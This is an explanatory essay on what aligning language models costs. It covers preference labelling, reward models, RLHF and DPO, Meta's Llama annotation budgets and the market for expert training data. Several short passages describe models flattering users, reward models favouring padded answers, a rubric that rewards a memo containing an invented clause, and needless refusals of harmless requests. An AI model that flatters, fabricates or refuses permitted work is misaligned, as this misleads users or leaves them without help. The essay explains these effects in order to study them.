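# The cost of aligning language models in proprietary laboratories and in small open projects

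## What aligning a language model involves and what has to be paid for

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This training gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not make it reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers add these behaviors afterwards through alignment, which means making a model behave as the people who build and use it intend. Companies that sell the strongest models put large teams and many millions of dollars into alignment. University groups, nonprofits and volunteers attempt the same work, and research on it, with a small fraction of the money. A comparison of their costs has to start with the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant, because each step involves different expenses.

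### From text predictor to assistant

Post-training is all the training that happens after a model has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows its effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A Meta base model, trained only to predict text, continued with George W. Bush's name and then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the Gregorian calendar. A model that Ai2 had built on the same base gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

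Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on those examples alone. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and hired some 40 contractors, whose work included writing example answers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lambert now suggests around a million prompts and finds that large sets of machine-written answers work best on most tasks.

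Writing a good answer is slow, and picking the better of two is much easier, so the next stage uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that pairs are used because they avoid the inconsistency of numerical scores. Labellers still disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which the company's researchers considered high for such a complex task.

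Training requires far more judgements than people can affordably supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human verdicts and stand in for the labellers. For one preference pair, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that this training minimises (the "loss") as follows:

$$L_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

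Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer the labeller preferred and *y_l* the one they rejected. The reward model gives each answer a single score, *r*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is σ of the first answer's score minus the second's.

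Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the probability σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs, which pushes the scores apart in the order the labellers chose. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.31.

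Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. What it maximises, on average, is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer *y*, π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. Without it, the language model can collapse onto a few answers that happen to score well. All this is expensive in computing, since developers have to train more than one model and generate new text throughout the run.

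Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip much of it. They started from a known result: the ideal solution to the problem above takes each answer's probability in the frozen copy, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for *r* expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO):

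$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbols are the same as before. To continue the example, let β be 0.1, and suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5. The bracket then holds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the loss is 0.31 again. (A rise of 5 looks enormous, but over an answer of 100 tokens it means that each token became about 5 per cent more probable.)

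DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training, which saves computing and engineering. It still needs preference pairs, so labelling costs the same. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as RLHF on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still gives better results where a team can afford the infrastructure, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

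Some responses, such as answers to sums or programs with tests, can be checked automatically, without a judge of taste. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that gives a reward only when such a check succeeds. The method shifts spending from labels to computing, which is usually measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1, its reasoning model, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for the earlier training on text prediction. That share has been growing, and research on how reinforcement learning scales now involves single test runs of 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Several recent recipes go further and train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and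 more than ten for DeepSeek V4, before merging their skills into one model.

That merging is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In AI feedback, a closely related method, a language model supplies the preference labels or grades. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 at 2026 prices, and an AI label less than one cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as consistent but more biased, because any slant in the labelling model is repeated across the whole dataset. The frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't regard the two as interchangeable. It is unknown how they mix them.

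### Two kinds of alignment work

So far, "alignment" has meant shaping the behaviour of a particular model. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they call the definition of the word "vague and confusing" and settle on the goal of a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. The word also covers research into why models misbehave and how to prevent it.

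Flattery shows how a company's alignment work differs from a researcher's. Models trained on human preferences tend to agree with their users too readily, partly because labellers like being agreed with. A company with this problem can rewrite its labelling instructions, buy new labels and retrain its assistant. A researcher would want to know which feature of the labels produces the flattery and whether another training method avoids it, and can often study this on a small model with public data. The company ends up with a better product and the researcher with a finding. One can at least compare two products on the same tests, but there is no agreed unit for findings, so a low price per research project is hard to interpret until somebody has judged what the project found.

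The cost of shaping a model to be safe is hard to isolate because post-training also teaches skills that few people would count as safety. Lambert and colleagues, for example, designed one recipe to improve knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. The total cost of post-training is therefore best read as an upper limit on what its safety part cost.

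### The account

Either kind of work can go through the same account:

**cost = (human labels × price per label) + (GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour) + staff**

A separate entry lists the inputs that a project got from others for free or cheaply, such as a downloaded base model, a public dataset, a stronger model's answers or donated computing.

The cost of labels should be calculated from the number a team bought, which can be well above the number it used. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early material. The price per pair also depends on the task. OpenAI had its labellers rank sets of four to nine answers. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these overlap so much that they are less useful than 36 independent pairs.

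The cost of computing is easy to underestimate because it includes development runs, which are the trial, failed and tuning runs that come before the run that produces the released model. Lambert estimates that working out a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs. The cost also depends on the hourly price. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU hours come to $294,000 at $2 an hour and $588,000 at $4.

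The following project is invented, with round numbers throughout.

| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20,000 human preference pairs at $5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Final run: 5,000 GPU-hours at $2 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Development runs: 100,000 GPU-hours at $2 | $200,000 | $310,000 |
| Staff: five people for half a year, at $200,000 a year each | $500,000 | $810,000 |
| Borrowed: 100,000 public example answers, at $10 each to write | $1,000,000 | $1,810,000 |
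| Borrowed: a base model that cost its maker $5 million | $5,000,000 | $6,810,000 |

The team spent $810,000, but it could announce, using only accurate figures, that it had aligned a model for $110,000. A group starting with nothing would need $6.8 million to repeat the work, about sixty times the $110,000 figure.

The right total depends on the question. The project's funders paid $810,000, and another university would need about the same amount to repeat the work, provided that the base model and the example answers remain free to download. The last two rows matter when someone claims that alignment has become cheap in general, because somebody paid for those inputs. But charging the whole $5 million to this one project would overstate its cost, as thousands of others may be using the same base model. Borrowed inputs should therefore be listed separately from the total, with their replacement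 cost where it is known.

If the team in the table replaces its human labels with AI feedback at one cent per label, its labelling bill falls from $100,000 to $200. That cuts the announced cost by about 90 per cent, from $110,000 to $10,200, but actual spending by only 12 per cent, to $710,200.

Real budgets differ from this one mostly in scale. *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the cost of post-training Meta's Llama 2 at roughly $10–20 million and Llama 3.1 at more than $50 million. These figures are an outsider's guesses, based mainly on spending on staff and data, plus computing.

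At the other end, "small" describes both a student project that costs hundreds of dollars and a nonprofit that spends millions. The nonprofit spends about ten thousand times as much as the student, a much wider gap than the one between the nonprofit and Meta. What the student can do with $500 therefore doesn't show what the nonprofit needs, and a finding about "small projects" means little unless it states how much they spent.

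### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

What a small project can reuse depends on what the owner of a model has released. With a closed model, the company keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") on its own machines. Outsiders can use only the model's answers to their prompts, for distillation or AI feedback, if the terms of service allow it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train them further with SFT, DPO or RLVR, even if the original data and code are not public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe, so others can rerun the training, find out which part of it caused a behaviour, and check much of the computing cost.

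Few developers go that far. In November 2024 no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous answers, according to Ai2's *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks*. Some models are only partly open. Ai2 published the data, code and recipe for Tülu 3's post-training, but the model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1, a base model with public weights and unreleased training data.

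Human preference data is the least public part of alignment. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent public sets come from the chip company NVIDIA. Secrecy partly explains why so little is released, but data vendors' standard contracts also often forbid buyers to publish the data.

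## Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1: a company's annotation budget in public

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a partial exception to the secrecy about human preference data. It did not release the data behind its Llama models, but for Llama 2 it published the number of labels, how it collected them and how it used them in training. It followed the method of OpenAI's InstructGPT on a much larger scale.

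### InstructGPT, the forerunner

OpenAI found its about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose people who did well on a test of recognising harmful answers. Their labels went into two of the project's three datasets: about 13,000 prompts with example answers for SFT, and 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model. The third dataset, 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, needed no labels. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons.

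Alignment took much less computing than pretraining, the original training on text prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measures both in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3, the base model, took 3,640. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which is 1.6 per cent of the pretraining figure. These numbers cover single runs and leave out the development runs.

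Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose the tuned one 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples of following instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences, so the tuned model's advantage did not merely reflect the tastes of the people who trained it.

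OpenAI also trained cheaper versions for comparison. The full InstructGPT model beat one trained with SFT alone about 73 per cent of the time. It beat two others, each tuned on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks, 78 and 79 per cent of the time. At least on prompts from OpenAI's customers, a modest number of labels made for the purpose helped more than a large amount of free data made for other purposes. The researchers concluded that spending on alignment was, for the moment, a better investment than training a larger model. But GPT-3 had received no such training before, and a large gain from the first 33,000 rankings doesn't show how much the next million would add.

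### Llama 2: from written answers to comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked the variety and quality needed for a conversational assistant. Meta got notably better results when it set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand from its own vendors instead. Data from different vendors produced markedly different models, so Meta had to check what it bought.

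Meta stopped collecting human-written examples for Llama 2 at 27,540. Its researchers had checked 180 of them by hand and were surprised to find that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. There was little point in paying people to write many more, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preference pairs.

For each pair, an annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta preferred single pairs to other formats mainly because they gave it more varied prompts. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data contains about 166,000. OpenAI's 33,000 rankings nominally yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million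 pairs, but these overlap heavily.

Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety separately because the two can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful to the person who asked but are unsafe. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and picked the safest response. Meta trained one reward model for each goal. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score when a prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was very low, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

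The reward models also made use of the annotators' grades. Meta added a margin, *m*, to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. With scores of 2 and 1 and no margin, the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. With a margin of 1 (an illustrative value), the term in brackets is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

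Touvron and colleagues then tested how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on pairs it had not seen. Random guessing would agree with them half the time.

| Annotator's grade | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
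| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The reward models did only slightly better than chance on pairs where annotators had little preference, though those labels presumably cost as much as the clear ones. The case for a separate safety model rests mostly on the clear pairs. On safety data overall, the helpfulness model scored 62.8 per cent, close to the safety model's 64.5, but on the pairs with the strongest preferences it scored 89.9 per cent against the safety model's 94.3.

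Meta used these reward models to train five successive versions of its assistant. At first it used only rejection sampling, in which the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. In the last stage Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through the sampling. The smaller models trained on its best answers, a form of distillation, so Meta didn't have to repeat the sampling at every size. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on answers from the second, so Meta had to bring back the best answers from all the earlier rounds.

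The PPO stage was short. Each step on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took 18 to 37 hours. The fine-tuning research as a whole took several months.

Some of the safety training needed hardly any new labels. Annotators wrote only a few thousand safe example answers. Meta then switched to comparisons because the model was soon writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator. Meta also put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, collected the improved answers, and trained the model to give them without the sentence. It filtered these answers with the safety reward model because the added sentence sometimes made a good answer vague.

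### Why Meta kept buying labels

Meta collected preference labels in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it had annotators compare answers from its latest models, because a reward model trained only on earlier models' answers could judge the new ones less accurately, even though the old labels were still correct.

Suppose an early version of an assistant often gets facts wrong. Most of the labels then compare a right answer with a wrong one, and the reward model learns to detect errors. After a few rounds the assistant seldom makes such errors, and its answers differ in other ways, such as whether they state a fact directly or surround it with three paragraphs of caveats. The old labels hardly covered that choice, so the reward model's scores for it are close to guesswork. If the padded answer happens to score higher, reinforcement learning will produce more padding. The penalty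 for moving away from the frozen copy slows this down within a round, but each round is meant to change the model.

Researchers knew of the problem before anyone sold a chatbot trained this way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a remedy in which people keep labelling while the language model trains, and the reward model starts afresh on all the labels 19 more times along the way. The number of labels required before training episode *n* was

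$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right)$$

where *N₀* is the number of labels at the start, *N* the number at the end and *T* the total number of episodes, two million. Take a project that starts with 10,000 labels and will finish with 60,000 (invented figures). It needs about 32,000 labels a quarter of the way through and 47,500 at the halfway point. Most of the buying comes early. The fresh labels mattered for summarising text but not for simpler tasks of style, so the need for them depends on what the model is learning.

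Anthropic tried the same thing with a conversational assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with fresh comparisons to models trained on a fixed set, but part of that preference may be because the preferred models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. The test also suggested another reason to buy new comparisons, because the newer models supplied many more examples at the top of the quality range, where a reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

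None of this gives the value of a weekly batch in dollars, but the mechanism is well established, and researchers have begun to look for ways to avoid the expense. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting an old reward model to the current model's answers during PPO, with faster training and better results on a test set. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a correction that requires no new answers or labels. If either approach works on a model as large as Meta's and across as wide a range of tasks, a good part of the repeat purchases would become unnecessary.

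### Llama 3.1: six rounds and far more machine-written data

A year after Llama 2, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons and new SFT data. Annotators again graded their preferences on four levels and could now edit the better answer, which gave a ranking of three answers. Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons, but reported that about 82 per cent concerned general English, 7 per cent coding, 6 per cent reasoning and the use of software tools, and 5 per cent other languages.

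Meta trained the reward model on labels from every round. It trained the language model on preferences with DPO, mainly using the latest batches for the reason just described. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta used only the pairs that annotators had graded "better" or "significantly better". It had also paid for labels on the other pairs, a kind that Llama 2's reward models had predicted poorly, but did not use them in training.

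People wrote only a small part of the SFT data. For each prompt from the annotators, the current model typically produced 10 to 30 answers and the reward model chose one. Meta also generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding. Its researchers thought that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding faults, but that synthetic data was cheaper, available in larger amounts and not limited by what annotators knew. Human annotations made up 2.4 per cent of the multilingual SFT data. For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on synthetic examples, because few people can be expected to read whole code repositories to write questions about them.

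Smaller models improved when trained on data written by a larger one, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got round this by running the code, which gave the model information it could not get by rereading its own work. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, received any error messages, and tried again. Only conversations that passed every check went into the training set. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

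Meta relied instead on human annotators to teach the model to use tools such as search engines. They compared or corrected individual messages within a task, including the model's choice of tool and its reasoning about the result. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use, so that the annotators had less to correct.

The price of a label would not include the expense of training specialist models for annotators to work with. To collect better annotations for code, Meta took a copy of the model partway through pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, most of them code. That is half as much text as it had used to train Llama 2. Meta did something similar for languages other than English. Annotators then worked with answers from these specialists, which were presumably more worth comparing.

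The safety work also involved much more than labelling. Meta filtered the pretraining data and trained the model to follow specific safety policies. It had people write adversarial prompts to measure how often the model gave harmful answers, and borderline prompts to measure how often it refused harmless requests. It also assessed whether the model gave people new help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and employed red teams, groups who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Meta released the models with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens what users type and what the model answers.

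### The bill

Neither paper gives a dollar figure for any of this. Lambert, working from outside the company, estimated the costs in Interconnects at well under $1 million for the first LLaMA, which had only instruction tuning, about $10–20 million for Llama 2, and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1. He also gave a price of $5–20 per human preference label, so the Llama 2 estimate can be checked against the number of labels.

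At $5 each, 1,418,091 labels would cost $7.1 million. At $20 each, they would cost $28.4 million, more than his estimate for the entire project. Even if staff and computing cost nothing, the average price per label would have to be below about $14 to keep the total within $20 million. A price of $5 would leave roughly $3–13 million for everything else, which is believable. The 27,540 written answers add little, since even at an assumed $50 each they would cost $1.4 million.

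The estimate therefore works if Meta paid prices near the bottom of the range, as a buyer of that size may well have done. It also depends on what counts as one label. Annotators for Llama 3.1 compared answers at every turn of a conversation, in a process Meta describes as similar to Llama 2's. If a vendor charges $20 for a conversation with four comparisons, each comparison costs $5. Because the price and the total come from the same person, this check can show that his numbers are consistent but can't confirm them.

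No label count has been published for Llama 3.1. Lambert assumes that Meta used about as much preference data as it did for Llama 2, which at his prices would again cost $7–28 million, and that its post-training team had about 200 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, the team would cost $50 million a year. With labels and computing added, his estimate of "more than $50 million" seems conservative for a year's work, and he says the figure could be much higher.

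InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took under 2 per cent of the computing used for pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining used 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $6.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and Lambert's estimate for its post-training is larger than that. He still calls post-training far cheaper than pretraining in general. The $6.6 million leaves out the staff and development runs for pretraining, which may explain the difference. Most of a post-training bill like Llama 2's goes to people, so cheaper chips would do little to reduce it.

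Few other organizations could have paid what Meta did for annotation. Lambert and colleagues describe even data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million as beyond the reach of open groups. At $5 a label, $1 million would buy 200,000 comparisons, a seventh of what Meta collected for Llama 2.

### What the labels bought

Llama 2 performed about as well as the ChatGPT of early 2023. On roughly 4,000 prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning, human raters preferred its largest version 36 per cent of the time, rated the two equal 31.5 per cent of the time and preferred ChatGPT in the remaining third. Llama 3.1's largest version was about level with a GPT-4 model from early 2024 in a test on some 7,000 prompts, and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone could download both Llama models, which made these results valuable far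 beyond Meta. But the scores reflect the whole project, and Llama 3.1's pretraining used almost 50 times as much computing as Llama 2's, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from annotators.

The Llama 2 paper has some more direct evidence. The researchers retrained reward models of several sizes as each weekly batch of labels was added to the dataset, and the models' accuracy was still rising when collection ended. Meta took this as a sign that more labels would have helped further. Touvron and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a better reward model directly produces a better assistant. That is plausible, but reward model accuracy is only a proxy for the quality of the assistant that people use.

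Meta also compared its reward models with judges that had not used its labels. When asked which of two answers was better, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1 per cent of the safety pairs. Meta's own models reached 63.2 and 64.5 per cent. On this measure, the labels gave Meta's models an advantage of about five or six percentage points over a general-purpose model, though Meta's models were trained on verdicts from the same annotation project that supplied the test. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether that advantage matters a lot or a little when a reward model scores answers throughout a training run.

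The best evidence concerns safety. Meta trained six versions of the model with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of its safety data, about 100,000 samples, and kept the roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. As the share rose, safety scores improved greatly and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. More safety data also led to more needless refusals. These remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 harmless requests written to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Because Meta's own reward models gave the safety and helpfulness scores, the experiment can't rule out that the assistant learned to score well on those models in particular. Still, it shows the effect of a known quantity of data, and safety took up only about a tenth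 of the training samples.

Meta did not test how much the other nine-tenths of the labels helped, for example by training an assistant with only 140,000 labels, a tenth of the total, and putting it in front of the same raters. The five versions of Llama 2 did improve, and GPT-4 judged that the last one beat ChatGPT in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. But each version had more labels, better reward models and more rounds of training than the one before, and the last also had a new algorithm, so these results do not isolate the effect of the extra labels.

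Testing properly whether a smaller budget would have been enough would have been expensive. Meta would have had to repeat every round on that budget, because even a random tenth of the finished dataset contains answers from models that earlier labels had already improved. A company in a hurry to release a product has little reason to do that, so Meta's two papers show that about 1.4 million labels were enough for a competitive assistant in 2023, but not that so many were necessary. Ai2 later trained Tülu 3 from the same Llama 3.1 base models without buying any human data.

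## The market for expert training data: what closed laboratories buy now

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 spent most of their effort comparing pairs of answers. By 2026, the laboratories behind the strongest closed models were paying lawyers, doctors and programmers to write whole tasks based on their work, along with marking schemes for them. These laboratories don't publish figures comparable to Meta's label counts, so most of what outsiders know about the spending comes from the companies that sell the data and from journalists who have seen those companies' financial records.

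### From comparing answers to simulated offices

As models improve, more of their remaining errors are ones that only a specialist would notice. Almost anyone can say which of two poems they prefer, but choosing between two opinions on a tax question takes someone who knows tax law. Pay varies with expertise, from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for some specialists, according to *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruitment company. The Turkish news site bianet reports that the specialists write complex prompts, evaluate the model's reasoning and grade its answers for accuracy.

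Laboratories also want models that work as agents, carrying out jobs of many steps with ordinary software. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese article on the American recruitment platform Handshake, explains why programming came first. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work on public sites such as GitHub, and anyone can run code to see whether it works. Petroleum engineers have no comparable public record. Textbooks cover their subject, but hardly anyone has written down how an engineer combines well readings, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, therefore looks for people who have done such work and rebuilds their files and software for a model to practise on. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, compares this to experts working inside a video game.

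The trade calls such a copy a reinforcement-learning environment. It combines imitation software, realistic files, a task and a way to score the model's actions. The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes start-ups that build fake versions of Excel and of Salesforce, a program for managing customers. In 2026 Mercor, the fastest-growing of the large data vendors, bought Deeptune, which builds environments. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Shao (2026) reported in December, in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, that Ooak, a Paris start-up that licenses company data and builds simulated workplaces, claims more than $100 million in annualised revenue.

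Anthropic has tried many start-ups, while OpenAI has a central team that manages its vendors, according to The Information. A single contract with one of the smaller start-ups costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Even the cheapest falls in the range that Lambert and colleagues described as unaffordable for open groups.

A high price doesn't guarantee careful work. One communications specialist told bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of people competing for them. The grading instructions kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. She went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. A single account can't show how common this is, but people who are rushed and given changing instructions will probably produce noisier labels.

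### One rubric, from lawyer to reward

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at reviewing leases. A property lawyer supplies a draft lease, the old lease and an email from the client, and asks for a one-page memo on what to renegotiate. Many memos would be acceptable, so a program can't check the answer as it would a sum. The lawyer instead writes a rubric, a list of things to look for in the answer, with points for each.

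| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Notices that the new lease puts no limit on rent increases | 4 |
| Notices that the tenant has lost the right to leave early | 3 |
| Proposes new wording for the rent clause | 2 |
| Keeps to one page | 1 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −5 |

The marking is usually left to AI feedback: a second language model decides only whether the memo meets each criterion. The reward is then

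$$R = \frac{1}{P}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

where *p_i* is the number of points for criterion *i*, *s_i* is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not, and *P* is the highest possible total, here 10.

The model in training writes four memos. Memo A has all the good points but includes an invented clause, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5 points and gets a reward of 0.5. Memo B omits the lost right to leave early and gets 0.7. Memo C covers only the rent problem and stays within the page limit, so it gets 0.5. Memo D meets only the page limit and gets 0.1. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.45. The model becomes more likely to write Memo B, which is 0.25 above the average, and less likely to write Memo D, which is 0.35 below it.

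Memo A also scores slightly above the average, so training encourages it a little, including its invented clause. If the lawyer had set the penalty at 7 points, memo A would have scored 0.3, below the new average of 0.4, and training would have discouraged it. The size of the penalty a lawyer sets can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages fabrication.

A preference label covers only two particular answers, so Meta had to buy new ones as its model changed, whereas a rubric can score any number of future memos. But once the model writes four memos that all score 1.0, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the task. Lord concedes in Huxiu that every skill Handshake teaches a model removes some future demand, but he says each new generation of models needs harder tasks. He has a commercial interest in that claim, though the way the reward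 is calculated supports it. Handshake is also developing automatic graders, including one called Gandalf, so that it needs fewer people for marking.

### Revenue, run rates and payouts

Reports on the data vendors mix up gross revenue, net revenue and run rate. Gross revenue is everything that customers pay. The vendor passes much of it on to its contractors, and some reports call the remainder net revenue. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is far more than the company has earned in any year. Gross revenue is the relevant figure for the cost of training models, because the laboratory pays the whole invoice.

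Mercor has the best-documented accounts. It took in $614 million gross in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The half-year total was 70 per cent more than Mercor's revenue in the whole of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, which would be some $410 million for the half-year, but it mistakes the 70 per cent for growth on the same half of the previous year.

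Mercor's annualised run rates are much higher than its yearly revenue. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investment-research profile, estimates a rate of $760 million at the end of 2025, more than double what the company earned that year. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that in July 2026 Foody announced a rate of $2 billion, and Sacra puts it at $3 billion by the end of October. These figures are consistent. A $2 billion rate in June means revenue of about $167 million that month, which leaves an average of $89 million for each of the previous five months, compared with $63 million a month at the end-of-2025 rate.

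Mercor's payouts are also consistent with a gross figure of $2.2 billion. The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That would come to about $1.5 billion a year, two thirds of the gross figure. It also works out at $133 per contractor per day. Sacra gives average earnings of more than $85 an hour, so the typical contractor seems to work an hour or two a day.

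Surge AI's revenue is harder to establish because the company is private and long took no outside money. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a mid-2025 Reuters report that the company was profitable and had annual revenue above $1 billion. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates annualised revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, mainly from about a dozen frontier laboratories. Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, which is plausible, but the article appeared in a small outlet and doesn't give a source for the figure.

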